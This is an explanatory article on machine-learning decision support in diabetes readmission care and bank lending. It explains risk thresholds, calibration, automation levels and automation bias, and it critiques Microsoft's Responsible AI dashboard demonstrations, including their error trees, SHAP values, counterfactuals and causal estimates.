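# Machine-learning dashboards as decision support in diabetes care and lending

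## What does it mean for a model to inform a decision?

In decision support, a computer model supplies information or advice and a person makes the decision. In medicine, the model may estimate how likely a patient is to return to hospital; in lending, how likely a borrower is to repay. The person may see the result as a number, as a coloured light, or on a dashboard, which is an interactive display of a model's predictions, errors and explanations. Microsoft offers its Responsible AI dashboard as an aid to "informed data-driven decisions", and its examples include a loan applicant and the progression of diabetes. The company lists mostly data scientists, product managers, risk officers and others who answer to auditors as intended users. It does not list clinicians or loan officers, who often have to make the decisions.

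When an adult with diabetes is ready to leave hospital, a clinician has to decide how much follow-up to arrange. *The Diabetes Transition of Hospital Care (DiaTOHC) Pilot Study* (Rubin, Gogineni and colleagues, 2022) tested additional support at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, where routine care already included a phone call within four days and an early appointment for patients who had a primary care doctor. The trial added diabetes teaching, an adjustment of the patient's drugs, weekly calls for a month and a referral for a nurse's home visit. Because this takes a lot of staff time, the researchers enrolled only patients with a predicted risk of at least 27% of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. The prediction came from the Diabetes Early Readmission Risk Indicator (DERRI), a model with ten inputs. These include employment status, insulin use before admission, laboratory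 results and any recent hospital stay, according to *Qualitative Assessment of a Novel Intervention to Reduce Hospital Readmission Risk*.

The other case is a loan officer reviewing an application. For *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 experts, about half of them employees of lending institutions, to reconstruct how German banks decide on consumer loans. The bank's system combines the bank's data on the applicant's income, spending and account history with a credit agency's score, and then shows a traffic light. Green means the officer should generally approve the loan, and red means the officer should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear answer, and the officer passes the file to a risk analyst. Staff may override the recommendation.

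These German systems run on rules that the bank's management sets. The interviewees said the systems used no machine learning, though some staff who used them every day called them AI. The distinction matters less to the officer than one might expect, because the officer receives a recommendation either way and somebody has to decide what to do with it.

### From a probability to a recommendation

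A classifier is a model that assigns a case to a class, such as "will default" or "will be back in hospital within 30 days". Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes. For a new case, most classifiers first estimate a probability between 0 and 1, called the risk estimate, and use it to choose the class.

Logistic regression is the simplest common example. It multiplies each input x by a weight b, adds up the results, and converts the sum z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). *Operational Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Targeted Intervention System Design in Healthcare* (Wong, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model for diabetic patients, using data from 130 US hospitals. The model identified five warning signs that staff know at discharge: a long stay, many diagnoses, several diabetes drugs, a hospital admission in the previous year, and no record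 of HbA1c, the standard blood test for average sugar over recent months.

A risk estimate does not recommend anything until someone adds a threshold, the probability at which the recommended action changes. Suppose that 1,000 patients go home and 113 of them are back within 30 days, which matches the 11.3% rate in the data that Wong and colleagues used. Suppose also that the hospital sets the threshold so that the model flags 200 patients for extra follow-up. A model of middling quality might then give counts like these, which are invented for illustration:

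| | Came back within 30 days | Did not come back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Model does not flag the patient | 73 | 727 | 800 |
| Total | 113 | 887 | 1,000 |

The 160 false positives are patients the model flagged who stayed well. The 73 false negatives are patients who came back without a flag. If the hospital lowers the threshold until the model flags 400 patients, it might catch 65 of the 113 instead of 40, but the false positives would rise from 160 to 335. No threshold makes both errors small unless the model separates the two groups well. The overall share of correct answers is also a poor measure of how useful the model is. The model in the table classifies 767 patients in 1,000 correctly, while a rule that never flags anyone would classify 887 correctly but miss every patient who comes back.

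When a lending model is built to detect defaults, a false positive is an applicant who would have repaid but gets a red light. A false negative is an applicant who gets a green light and then defaults. The bank discovers a false negative when the payments stop, but it rarely discovers a false positive, because an applicant who gets no loan has no chance to repay it.

Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so the choice is as much about priorities as statistics. Rubin and colleagues used 27%. *Derivation and Validation of Prediction Models for Prolonged Length of Stay* gives a best cutoff of 14.8% for a newer model for older patients with type 2 diabetes. A patient with an estimate of 20% would be below the first threshold and above the second. The models and patients also differ, so neither figure shows the other to be wrong. Wong and colleagues set no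 fixed probability. They rank the patients and give follow-up to as many as the staff can manage, say the top 10 or 20%, so the effective threshold changes with staffing.

The AUC, or C statistic, is the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, regardless of the cutoff used to act on its estimates. It is the chance that the model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted than to a randomly chosen patient who was not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The logistic regression that Wong and colleagues describe scored 0.554, barely better than chance. *External Validation of the Diabetes Early Re-admission Risk Indicator (DERRI™)* (2018) reports that DERRI scored 0.634 on 105,974 discharges from two academic medical centers. The newer model for older patients scored 0.769 on held-back patients from its own development data,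 but 0.633 and 0.671 on two outside groups. A clinician whose hospital buys such a tool should expect performance closer to the outside figures.

Wong and colleagues argue that even a weak ranking is worth having when staff time is short. This is reasonable as far as it goes, since calling patients at the top of a slightly informative list is better than calling at random. Their estimate of the benefit needs more caution. In the simulation built on the 0.554 model, follow-up for the riskiest fifth cut readmissions from 11.77% to 9.15%. By a rough calculation, a ranking that weak puts only about a quarter of readmissions in the top fifth, so the follow-up would have to prevent most of the readmissions in that group. The result therefore depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions about phone calls and very little on the model.

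Calibration is agreement between estimated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five of the patients it gives a 20% risk will return to the hospital. The standard check sorts patients into tenths by predicted risk and compares the average prediction in each tenth with the observed frequency. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* illustrates this check with a diabetes model. The Philadelphia trial allows a cruder comparison. DERRI gave the 46 patients in the usual-care group an average risk of 37.5%, and 15 of them (32.6%) returned. With so few patients, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

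A model can be well calibrated and still rank patients poorly. One that gave every patient in the table a risk of 11.3% would be perfectly calibrated on average but useless for choosing whom to call. A model can also rank patients well but give risks that are all too low, for instance after a move from a hospital where 11% of patients return to one where 18% do. Risks that are too low matter more to a clinician who reads the percentage than to one who only works down a ranked list.

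### Four ways to divide the work

A hospital or a bank with a working classifier still has to choose how the output reaches the decision. There are four main arrangements.

1. The model decides. An online lender pays out or refuses with nobody looking at the file.
2. The model decides and a person reviews some cases, such as large loans, complaints or a random sample.
3. A person decides after seeing the model's output.
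4. A person decides first, then sees the output, and may revise.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls the third arrangement AI-first and the fourth human-first. The order matters because a loan officer who has already written "approve" reads a red light on the dashboard differently from one who has not yet opened the file.

Real organisations mix these arrangements. In the German banks, decisions with a green or red light follow the third arrangement. A yellow light doesn't fit any of the four neatly, because the system makes no recommendation and the analyst decides largely independently of it. Front-desk staff also sometimes leave the automated route and process an application by hand.

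"Inform" and "automate" are therefore the ends of a range, and engineers have long had a scale for it. Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels in 1978, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the list the form in which most people now know it. In paraphrase:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
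3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It acts unless the person vetoes within a set time.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program settles whether the person hears of it.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The traffic light is at level 4, or at level 5 if the officer's click releases the money. A lender with no staff in the process is at level 7 or above. A bare risk estimate is harder to place because it names no action. Here it helps that Parasuraman and colleagues also divide a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level. At discharge, the analysis may be almost fully automatic, since no clinician recomputes the estimate, but the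 clinician still chooses the follow-up. Decision support usually automates much of the analysis and little of the choice. The scale does not account for timing, so the third and fourth arrangements can be at the same level and differ only in what the person has done before the suggestion appears.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to placing automation and human control on a single line, where more of one means less of the other. He treats them as separate dimensions and thinks good design can provide a high degree of both. He also quotes Sheridan's later surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels. The objection is strong in lending, where a risk analyst with an excellent score on the screen and full authority to ignore it has a high degree of both automation and control. The list is still useful for the narrower question of what happens if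 the person does nothing. Up to level 5 nothing happens, and from level 6 the computer acts.

### Why keep a person, and the worry about it

The most concrete reason to keep a person in the decision is that the person may have information the model lacks. One bank adviser told Züger and colleagues about a couple in which the man had accepted a severance offer shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the payment easily covered the gap, but the system treated him as an applicant without income. Another interviewee complained that online forms have no free-text field for explaining such things. Facts like these, which are hard to code as data, are called soft information. Clinicians have it too, and may know that a patient lives alone or did not follow the instructions about insulin.

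The argument holds only to the extent that the person knows something the model's recommendation does not already reflect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of a physician who counts key test results twice, not realising that the recommendation already incorporates them. Soft information can also be prejudice. The adviser who described the severance case had heard colleagues turn down a sound business customer because another firm in the same sector had once defaulted.

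Accountability is another reason. Patients, applicants, courts and regulators all want someone to answer for the decision, but it is less clear who that should be. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), a review in which decision support was the most common role for AI, found continuing debate over whether clinicians, developers or others are liable when a patient is harmed. Züger and colleagues add that people should not be liable for outcomes they have no means to influence. A loan officer who has two minutes per file and cannot see the reasons behind a red light has little control over the decision, despite being responsible for it.

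An applicant can also argue with a person. One banker recalled a home loan for a couple on parental leave that he had never expected the bank to approve. An employee found the couple's situation understandable, and the bank handled everything manually. An automated system can accept a corrected income figure, but it can't act on the argument that current income is the wrong thing to consider.

All three reasons assume that the person exercises judgment, but the usual worry is that the person simply follows the model. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to do nothing when the system raises no alert, even when other available evidence shows that this is wrong. At discharge, for example, a clinician may skip the phone call for a frail patient because the patient was not on the high-risk list. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a model's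 advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. A bank cannot detect either error by counting overrides, because an officer who never overrides the model may have a very good system or may have stopped reading the files.

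## What does a decision-support dashboard show?

To judge when to override a model, a clinician or loan officer needs some idea of where it tends to be wrong. Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard is one attempt to show this. *Responsible AI dashboard* (Sameki and Nushi, 2021) introduced the tool in December 2021, and Microsoft has since published demonstrations with a hospital readmission model and a home loan model.

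The dashboard combines several open-source packages that data scientists previously had to run separately. A developer supplies a trained model, its training data and a set of test cases, which are past cases with known outcomes. The dashboard runs the model on the test cases and displays the results in panels. Four panels cover predictions: error analysis, performance by group, data exploration and feature importance. The other two cover how a prediction might change (counterfactual explanations) and how a real outcome might change (causal effects).

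The Responsible AI dashboard is five years old but still in use. Microsoft documents it as part of Azure Machine Learning, its cloud service for building models. In March 2025 the company removed an older explanations tab, and a moderator told Smith (2025), in *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*, to move to the Responsible AI dashboard. piwheels' *azureml-responsibleai* lists a release of the Azure package from February 2026. The open-source version may get less attention, because its latest release as of January 2025 was six months old, according to RepositoryStats' *microsoft/responsible-ai-toolbox*.

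### Where the errors are

The error tree is itself a small model. The software marks each test prediction as right or wrong, then searches for the input and cut-off that best separate the wrong ones from the right ones, such as "at least one previous hospital stay". It splits the cases there and repeats the search within each part. Each node of the tree is a cohort, a subgroup of cases defined by shared feature values. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* defines three figures for each node:

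- Error rate is the share of the cohort's cases that the model got wrong.
- Error coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the cohort.
- Data representation is the number of cases in the cohort.

A user with a hunch can skip the tree and pick one or two inputs for a heat map, a grid that shows the same error figures for each combination of values.

The readmission demonstration and the model that Wong and colleagues describe use the same public records, which come from 130 US hospitals between 1999 and 2008. Each record covers a hospital stay of one to 14 days by a patient with diabetes. According to Fairlearn's *Diabetes 130-Hospitals Dataset*, it includes demographics, diagnoses, diabetes drugs, visits in the preceding year and whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days. In Microsoft's test, the classifier was wrong for 168 of 994 patients, or about 17%.

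Error rate and error coverage are easy to confuse. A workshop page on this model, *Find errors using Heat map*, reports an error rate of 18.79% and an error coverage of 73.81% for patients over 60, and treats the coverage figure as a serious problem. But about two-thirds of the test patients were over 60, so they would account for about two-thirds of the errors even if age made no difference. The model does somewhat worse on older patients, but the coverage figure makes the gap look much bigger than it is.

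The tree showed larger differences. *Find model errors*, from the same workshop, defines the worst cohort as patients with at least one inpatient stay in the previous year and between 12 and 21 medications. Patients in the best cohort had no such stay, at most six diagnoses and at most 56 laboratory procedures. According to *Model Overview*, the model was right for 66% of patients in the worst cohort and 94% in the best.

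The model was accurate for healthier patients mainly because few of them were readmitted, so predicting "not readmitted" was nearly always right. A clinician might mistake this accuracy for skill at spotting readmissions, but the model's recall, the share of readmitted patients it flagged, was below 25% in every cohort. An error tree finds the patients whose outcomes the model got wrong most often, and these may be the patients whose outcomes are hardest to predict. Because the software searches for the subgroups with the highest error rates, those rates will tend to be somewhat lower on new data.

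### What the accuracy figure leaves out

The model flagged 33 of the 994 patients, and 24 of those came back. It missed 159 others who came back. It was right for 83.1% of patients, compared with 81.6% for a rule that never flags anyone. *Model Overview* mislabels some of the counts, but the precision and recall it gives fit only the counts given here. A Microsoft tutorial on the same demonstration gives slightly different counts, 198 patients who returned and 41 flags, perhaps from another training run.

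Microsoft suggests reporting the result in a scorecard, a PDF summary that the dashboard can produce for managers and auditors who don't use the software. *How to create a Responsible AI dashboard to debug AI models* (Yakubu, 2023) sets the scorecard for this model to require an accuracy of at least 80%. The model meets that requirement, but the rule that never flags anyone would meet it too.

The panel for comparing groups is more helpful. *Feature Cohort* splits the patients by their number of previous inpatient stays. For the 943 patients with fewer than three, accuracy was 83.8%, but recall was only 1.3%. Together with the overall counts, the published rates imply the following:

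| Previous inpatient stays | Patients | Flagged | Flagged and returned | Not flagged | Not flagged but returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than three | 943 | 5 | 2 | 938 | 150 |
| Three or more | 51 | 28 | 22 | 23 | 9 |
| Total | 994 | 33 | 24 | 961 | 159 |

The model gave 28 of its 33 flags to the 51 patients with three or more previous hospital stays. It does little more than pick out people who have been in hospital a lot, which a nurse could do from the chart. It almost never flags anyone else, even though about one in six of the other patients returned.

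The table also shows that, of the 23 patients with three or more previous stays whom the model did not flag, nine came back. A clinician who knew this would not cancel such a patient's follow-up call just because the screen shows no warning. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, but even the low end is higher than the average for all patients.

### Men, women and missing groups

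The loan demonstration has a much more accurate model and a less obvious problem. The GitHub user rkamat25 (2023) added the demonstration to Azure's collection of example notebooks. The model is a logistic regression with 13 inputs, including income, credit score, the number of open credit accounts and gender. It was wrong for 25 of 1,050 applicants, about 2.4%. The error tree showed an error rate of over 16% among applicants who wanted a very short loan and were using more than 14.5% of their available credit. The model made no errors for applicants who wanted equally short loans but used less of their credit. Error rates were almost the same across credit score groups, ranging from 2.16% to 2.55%.

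A loan officer could use the first finding by looking more closely at short loans for people with high card balances. The data exploration panel suggests why the model makes more errors on these loans. In the data, nearly everyone in the cohort with no errors was approved, so a model that always approves would do well there. The error-prone cohort is small and its outcomes are more mixed, so the model had few examples for learning to tell approvals from denials. rkamat25 recommends collecting more data on both groups and retraining.

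The most important finding is that the model is about equally accurate for men and women, but its errors favor men over women. In this demonstration "positive" means approval, so a false positive is a risky borrower whom the model approves, and a false negative is a good borrower whom it rejects. The false positive rate is much higher for men, and the false negative rate is much higher for women.

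An accuracy comparison alone would miss this. Yakubu chose that comparison for the readmission scorecard, which divides the accuracy in the worst group by the accuracy in the best. With the loan model, that ratio would be close to 1 for gender, so the scorecard would not show a problem. The dashboard can also compare selection rates, which a course hosted on DagsHub defines as the share of each group that gets the favourable prediction. Someone still has to choose the measure, and in lending the two error rates matter most because they reflect the bank's losses and the applicants it wrongly turns away.

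It is also unclear what counts as an error here. rkamat25 describes the model as predicting repayment, but the list of variables defines the target as the status of the loan application. If the list is correct, the model learned to copy earlier decisions. A "false positive" would then be an applicant whom the model approved and an earlier decision-maker rejected, and nobody could say which was right. The dashboard computes the same error rates in either case, so a loan officer needs to know what the outcome column contains before reading the panels.

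The data exploration chart for the readmission data shows that 77% of the test patients are white, 19% are Black and 2% are Hispanic. Microsoft concludes that the model would make many wrong predictions in places with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. That may be true, but the chart shows only how many patients are in each group. Two percent of 994 is about 20 people, of whom perhaps four returned to hospital. That is far too few for a clinician to judge how well the model works for Hispanic patients.

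Readers also need to know some statistics to interpret the charts. Microsoft's tutorial reports that 35% of white patients and 22% of Black patients use Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, and describes the difference as not significant. But in groups of 751 and 202 patients, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand samples.

### How feature importance works

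Feature importance measures how much an input moved the model's prediction, either overall or in one case. The dashboard computes it with a method called SHAP, based on a 1953 proposal by the economist Lloyd Shapley for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. In a loan model, the team members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between an applicant's risk estimate and the average estimate.

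Suppose that a model uses only two inputs, income and the share of available credit in use. An applicant has a low income and high credit use, and the model puts the risk of default at 40%, against an average of 10%. To divide the 30 points between the two inputs, the method needs to know what the model would estimate with only one of them. It gets this by keeping one of the applicant's values, filling in the other from many different applicants, and averaging the results. The invented figures are:

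| Values taken from this applicant | Average risk estimate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Low income only | 14% |
| High credit use only | 20% |
| Both | 40% |

If income comes first, it adds 4 points and credit use adds the remaining 26. If credit use comes first, it adds 10 points and income adds 20. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

- income: ½ × (4 + 20) = 12 points
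- credit use: ½ × (26 + 10) = 18 points

The two values add up to the full 30 points, which is one of the method's main attractions. The 13 inputs in the loan demonstration can be ordered in more than six billion ways, so software uses shortcuts. The shortcut in Microsoft's dashboard works on decision trees, but the original model may be of another kind. According to Microsoft, the dashboard therefore trains a second, tree-based model to imitate the original and bases its explanations on that second model. If the imitation is poor for some group of applicants, their explanations will be wrong too.

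Even a correct Shapley value is easy to misread. An officer who sees "income: +12 points" might assume that the estimate would fall by 12 points if the applicant had a typical income. In the example, it would fall by 20 points, from 40% to 20%. Most of the extra risk comes from the combination of low income and high credit use, and the method splits this joint effect equally between the two factors. The 12 points are income's share of the prediction and don't measure how much the estimate would change if income changed.

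For the model as a whole, the dashboard ranks inputs by the average size of their effect. In the loan demonstration, the top four are pre-approval, the number of open credit accounts, credit score and gender. Being male pushed the model towards approval and being female towards rejection. This is probably the most useful panel result in either demonstration, since it gives a bank a clear reason to stop using the model, at least where the law bans lenders from considering an applicant's sex. rkamat25 suggests rebalancing the training data or applying a correction method from Fairlearn.

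Pre-approval, the model's top input, means that credit bureaus have already assessed the applicant and found them suitable. A loan officer who sees a favourable result from the model and a pre-approval in the file may count them as two separate points in the applicant's favour, even though the model's result is largely a consequence of the pre-approval.

For readmission, the most important inputs are previous inpatient stays, age, the number of diagnoses, previous emergency visits and the number of medications. Microsoft also examines two patients for whom the model's prediction was wrong. The model predicted that the first would not be readmitted, but the patient was. Previous stays, age, blood glucose and the number of medications had raised the estimated risk of readmission, while admission source, previous emergency visits, gender and insulin had lowered it. Microsoft calls the last four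 inputs "erroneous" because they contributed to the wrong prediction.

Even a well-calibrated model gives low risks to some patients who return. For each of them, some inputs will have lowered the estimate, but that doesn't make those inputs wrong. A single missed patient can show how the model reached its estimate, but judging whether the estimate was reasonable requires looking at many similar patients.

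The same panel can plot how one patient's estimate changes as one input varies and the rest stay fixed. For both patients, the model gave the highest risk of readmission when the HbA1c result was above 8%. A clinician would find that plausible, and the opposite pattern would be a good reason to distrust the model. Someone with medical knowledge can do this check better than a data scientist.

### Checking a model and advising on a case

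All four panels help people decide whether a model is good enough to use, and for whom. That decision falls mostly to a hospital committee or a bank's risk department, which makes it once, before the first patient or applicant sees the result. The clinician at discharge has to decide what to do about one patient whose outcome is still unknown.

Microsoft's list of intended users includes no clinicians or loan officers, and it fits the first task much better. The listed role closest to advising on a case is "providers of AI solutions who want to explain model decisions to users", but the provider reads the dashboard and the user gets the explanation second-hand. Microsoft's training module on the readmission model is for data scientists and AI developers. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, Nushi describes turning research code into a usable tool by asking what data scientists would need and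 what would make them more productive.

Microsoft's other material makes more ambitious claims for the dashboard. *Responsible AI Dashboard*, a workshop page, says the tool helps decision-makers make well-informed decisions based on a model's results, and rkamat25 expects financial professionals to use it to understand the model and guide rejected clients. But the readmission tutorials carry a disclaimer that Microsoft's products are not medical devices and are no substitute for professional judgment. These positions are compatible only if "decision-maker" mostly means someone making decisions about the model.

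Clinicians and loan officers could still use some of what the dashboard shows. The individual feature importance panel comes closest to advice on a case because it shows which inputs raised or lowered one estimate, though such explanations may not lead to better decisions. A cohort's test results may be more useful. For example, a developer could display the figure of nine returns among 23 unflagged patients next to the risk estimate for the next patient with three or more previous stays. The dashboard doesn't do this by itself because it works on a fixed set of test cases that a developer has loaded.

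The tool handles only tabular data, meaning rows of numbers and categories, so it can't use a nurse's free-text notes or an applicant's letter. It also displays at most 5,000 cases, which can leave very few in a subgroup. In a random sample of 5,000 patients with the same make-up as the readmission data, about 100 would be Hispanic, and only around 11 of those would return within 30 days. One or two patients more or less would noticeably change the error rate.

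The data behind the demonstrations are a bigger limit. The most recent patients in the readmission records left hospital in 2008, before several of today's main diabetes drugs reached the market. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, trained new models on all 101,766 hospital stays. Their standard model had an AUC of 0.648, and they do not think their results justify clinical use. The public records don't give the year or hospital for each stay, so the researchers could not test whether a model gets worse over time or works better in some hospitals than others.

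The demonstration's test patients also differ from the full data. About 18% of them returned within 30 days, compared with 11% of the stays in Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An's test set. A hospital would need to check the calibration of the risk estimates on its own patients before relying on them. It also could not assume that the weak spots would be the same. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes how researcher Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting and tried them in another. Some of the most accurate models in the first setting failed for large subgroups in the second.

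rkamat25 used synthetic loan applicants to protect privacy and warns that some of the figures may look odd as a result. The 2.4% error rate therefore doesn't measure how accurately a bank could predict repayment, and the pattern for men and women comes from the method used to generate the data. A bank has to run the comparison on its own applicants to find out whether its model treats men and women differently, and it will know the outcomes only for those who got a loan.

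## Can a dashboard tell a patient or an applicant what to change?

The two remaining panels in Microsoft's dashboard are the counterfactual panel, which is about changing a prediction, and the causal panel, which is about changing a real outcome. Sameki and Nushi present both as aids to decision-making. They give the examples of using the counterfactual panel to find the smallest change that would get an end user a different outcome from the model, and the causal panel to estimate how eating less red meat affects the progression of diabetes.

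The difference matters more to a patient than to a loan applicant. A rejected applicant wants the loan, and the bank's decision largely follows the prediction, so a change that flips the prediction helps the applicant even if nothing else improves. A more favorable prediction does not in itself help a patient. In the Philadelphia trial, a patient whose estimate fell below 27% without any improvement in health would only have lost the chance of extra follow-up.

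Microsoft's tutorial on the counterfactual panel treats lending and diabetes care as alike. In its examples, a loan officer advises a customer to raise a credit score by 75 points or a salary by $10,000, and a doctor advises a pre-diabetic patient to lower their BMI or blood glucose. The model is the right source for the loan officer's advice because that advice is about the model itself. The doctor's advice may well be good, but it is about the patient's body, so the evidence for it has to come from medical research. The change in a classifier's prediction when BMI is lowered doesn't show what losing weight would do for the patient.

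### Finding a case the model would approve

The dashboard generates counterfactual explanations with DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), an open-source library from Microsoft researchers and a university colleague. According to Microsoft's *Open-source library provides explanation for machine learning through diverse counterfactuals*, they built it because a list of important inputs is of little use to a rejected applicant. Changing the most important inputs may not change the decision, and some, such as age, cannot be changed.

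Earlier methods looked for one changed case at a time. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, set out the best-known formula, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. It picks the changed case c that minimises

loss(f(c), y) + distance(x, c)

Here x is the actual case, f is the model and y is the class the person wants. The first term penalises a changed case that does not reach that class, and the second grows as c moves away from x. DiCE searches for several cases at once and adds a reward for variety. In simplified form, it minimises

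average loss + λ₁ × average distance − λ₂ × diversity

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the developer can set.

Suppose a lender's model has only two inputs, annual income in thousands of dollars and the percentage of available credit in use. It computes a score of 0.1 × income − 0.05 × credit use − 2 and approves anyone who scores at least 0. An applicant earns $40,000 and uses 60% of their credit, so their score is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1 and the model rejects the application. To compare changes in dollars with changes in percentage points, the software divides each change by the typical spread of that input, here $20,000 for income and 20 points for credit use.

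| Changed case | Income | Credit use | Score | Distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | 60% | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | $51,000 | 60% | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| C | $40,000 | 40% | 0 | 1.00 |

A and B are the closest, but anyone who has seen A learns nothing from B. For two cases at a distance d from each other, DiCE's diversity term is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0.09 for A and B and 0.84 for A and C. All three cases reach approval, so the loss is zero. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, the total is about 0.17 for A and B and about −0.47 for A and C. Lower is better, so the applicant sees A and C, which give one suggestion about income and one about credit use.

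This distance is statistical and has little to do with effort. The software treats A as half as far away as C, although someone who could pay down a credit card within months may be unable to get a 25% pay rise. Developers can partly correct for this by specifying which inputs may vary, by how much, and how hard each is to change. InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* also recommends sparse suggestions, which change only a few inputs.

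### Advice from the two demonstrations

In the loan demonstration, rkamat25 selects a rejected applicant, number 589, and the dashboard lists ten changed versions that the model would probably approve. rkamat25 notes that the applicant's income is relatively low and enters 22,000 instead. The prediction changes to approval, and rkamat25 calls this useful information to pass on to the applicant. But the data dictionary gives monthly income in thousands of dollars, so the advice would be to earn $22 million a month. If the column actually holds plain dollars, the advice would still be to earn $264,000 a year.

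Even with the right units, the test would show very little. The model is a logistic regression, so if income has a positive weight, a high enough income will get anyone approved, whatever else is in the file. The applicant needs to know the lowest income that would have been enough, which the demonstration doesn't give, though a user could find it by trying smaller numbers. Income also isn't among this model's four most important inputs, but gender is. Unless a developer locks the gender input, the search could return a change from female to male as a way to get approved.

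This kind of suggestion appears in the readmission demonstration. Microsoft picks patient 489, who had six hospital stays and four emergency visits in the past year. The model predicts that the patient will be readmitted. One of the ten suggestions sets both numbers to zero. Another sets the hospital stays to zero and changes the patient's race from African-American to Caucasian. Microsoft rejects the change of race as unrealistic and tells developers to exclude such inputs with a setting called features_to_vary. It does not object to the suggestion that sets both numbers to zero, although nobody can change the number of hospital stays in the past year.

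For the imaginary version of the patient with no past stays or emergency visits, the model's prediction changes to "not readmitted", with a probability of 79.8%. The risk of readmission is still about 20%, which is average for the test patients in this tutorial.

If a developer stops the search from altering anything a patient can't change, it can no longer vary most of the model's important inputs. The number of medications might remain, and the search could then suggest taking fewer. But patients on fewer drugs probably return to hospital less often because they were healthier to begin with. If a patient stopped taking a drug they needed, the model would predict a lower risk of readmission, but the patient might well end up back in hospital.

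### A better score with the same debt

Suppose the loan applicant owes $6,000 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000, which is the 60% credit use in the file. The model would approve the loan at 40%. The applicant can reach 40% by paying off $2,000 or by getting the card company to raise the limit to $15,000. The model's score is 0 in both cases, although only paying off the $2,000 reduces the debt.

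In the first case, the applicant's card debt is a third smaller. In the second, the credit limit is higher but income and debt are unchanged, so there is no reason to expect better repayment, and the applicant can now borrow more easily. The bank has made a loan with the risk it meant to refuse. The model can't distinguish the two cases because it has learned only that people with low credit use tended to repay, whatever the reason.

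A more accurate model would not necessarily solve this. NeurIPS's *Causal Modeling, Neuroscience, Genomics*, a 2025 conference abstract, warns that diabetes models trained on past records can predict well and still respond nonsensically to a simulated dose of insulin. One possible reason is that patients take more insulin when their blood sugar is high, so a model may learn to associate the two. The abstract proposes building medical knowledge about which treatments have larger effects into the training, so that the model learns more plausible responses. Lenatti, in a doctoral thesis, makes the same objection to counterfactual explanations, which rely on associations in the data, some of them spurious, and can lead to recommendations that no patient could carry out.

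### Estimating an effect from past records

The causal panel runs on EconML, a Python package that estimates effects with double machine learning. It doesn't examine the classifier. According to Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning Responsible AI Dashboard*, the preview version needs a model to run but accepts a dummy model if the user wants only the causal analysis. The user names one or more treatments, the factors whose effect they want to know, and the other variables serve as controls.

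Suppose that a clinic wants to know whether walking lowers HbA1c, the measure of average blood sugar. Its records show that patients who walk more have lower values, but these patients may also be younger and healthier. Double machine learning tries to remove that difference in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the outcome (HbA1c) from the controls, such as age and earlier test results.
2. Train another to predict the treatment (hours walked) from the same controls.
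3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value. What is left over is the residual.
4. Measure how the outcome residuals move with the treatment residuals.

In the simplest version, with Ỹ for the outcome residual and T̃ for the treatment residual, the estimated effect of one more unit of treatment is

θ = Σ T̃Ỹ / Σ T̃²

Four invented patients are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Patient | Hours walked per week | Predicted hours | T̃ | HbA1c (%) | Predicted HbA1c | Ỹ |
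|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | +1 | 6.8 | 7.0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 7.2 | 7.0 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | +2 | 8.0 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 8.8 | 8.5 | +0.3 |

The products of the residuals add up to −2.0 and the squares of T̃ add up to 10, so θ is −0.2. Each extra hour of walking lowers HbA1c by an estimated 0.2 percentage points. A straight line fitted to the raw figures would have a slope of −0.34, because part of that slope comes from the better health of the first two patients.

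Analysts predict each patient's values with models trained on other patients, because a model can partly memorise the cases it has seen. According to Microsoft, the method's advantages are that any machine-learning algorithm can make the two predictions, the final estimate comes with a confidence interval, and the estimated effect can vary with a patient's characteristics.

The result is reliable only if two assumptions hold. The first is that the data include every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Patients with painful feet walk less, and their diabetes may also be worse. If the clinic doesn't record foot problems, the estimated effect of walking will include a difference that is due to the severity of the disease. Adding more patients won't fix this, and no test on the data can rule it out.

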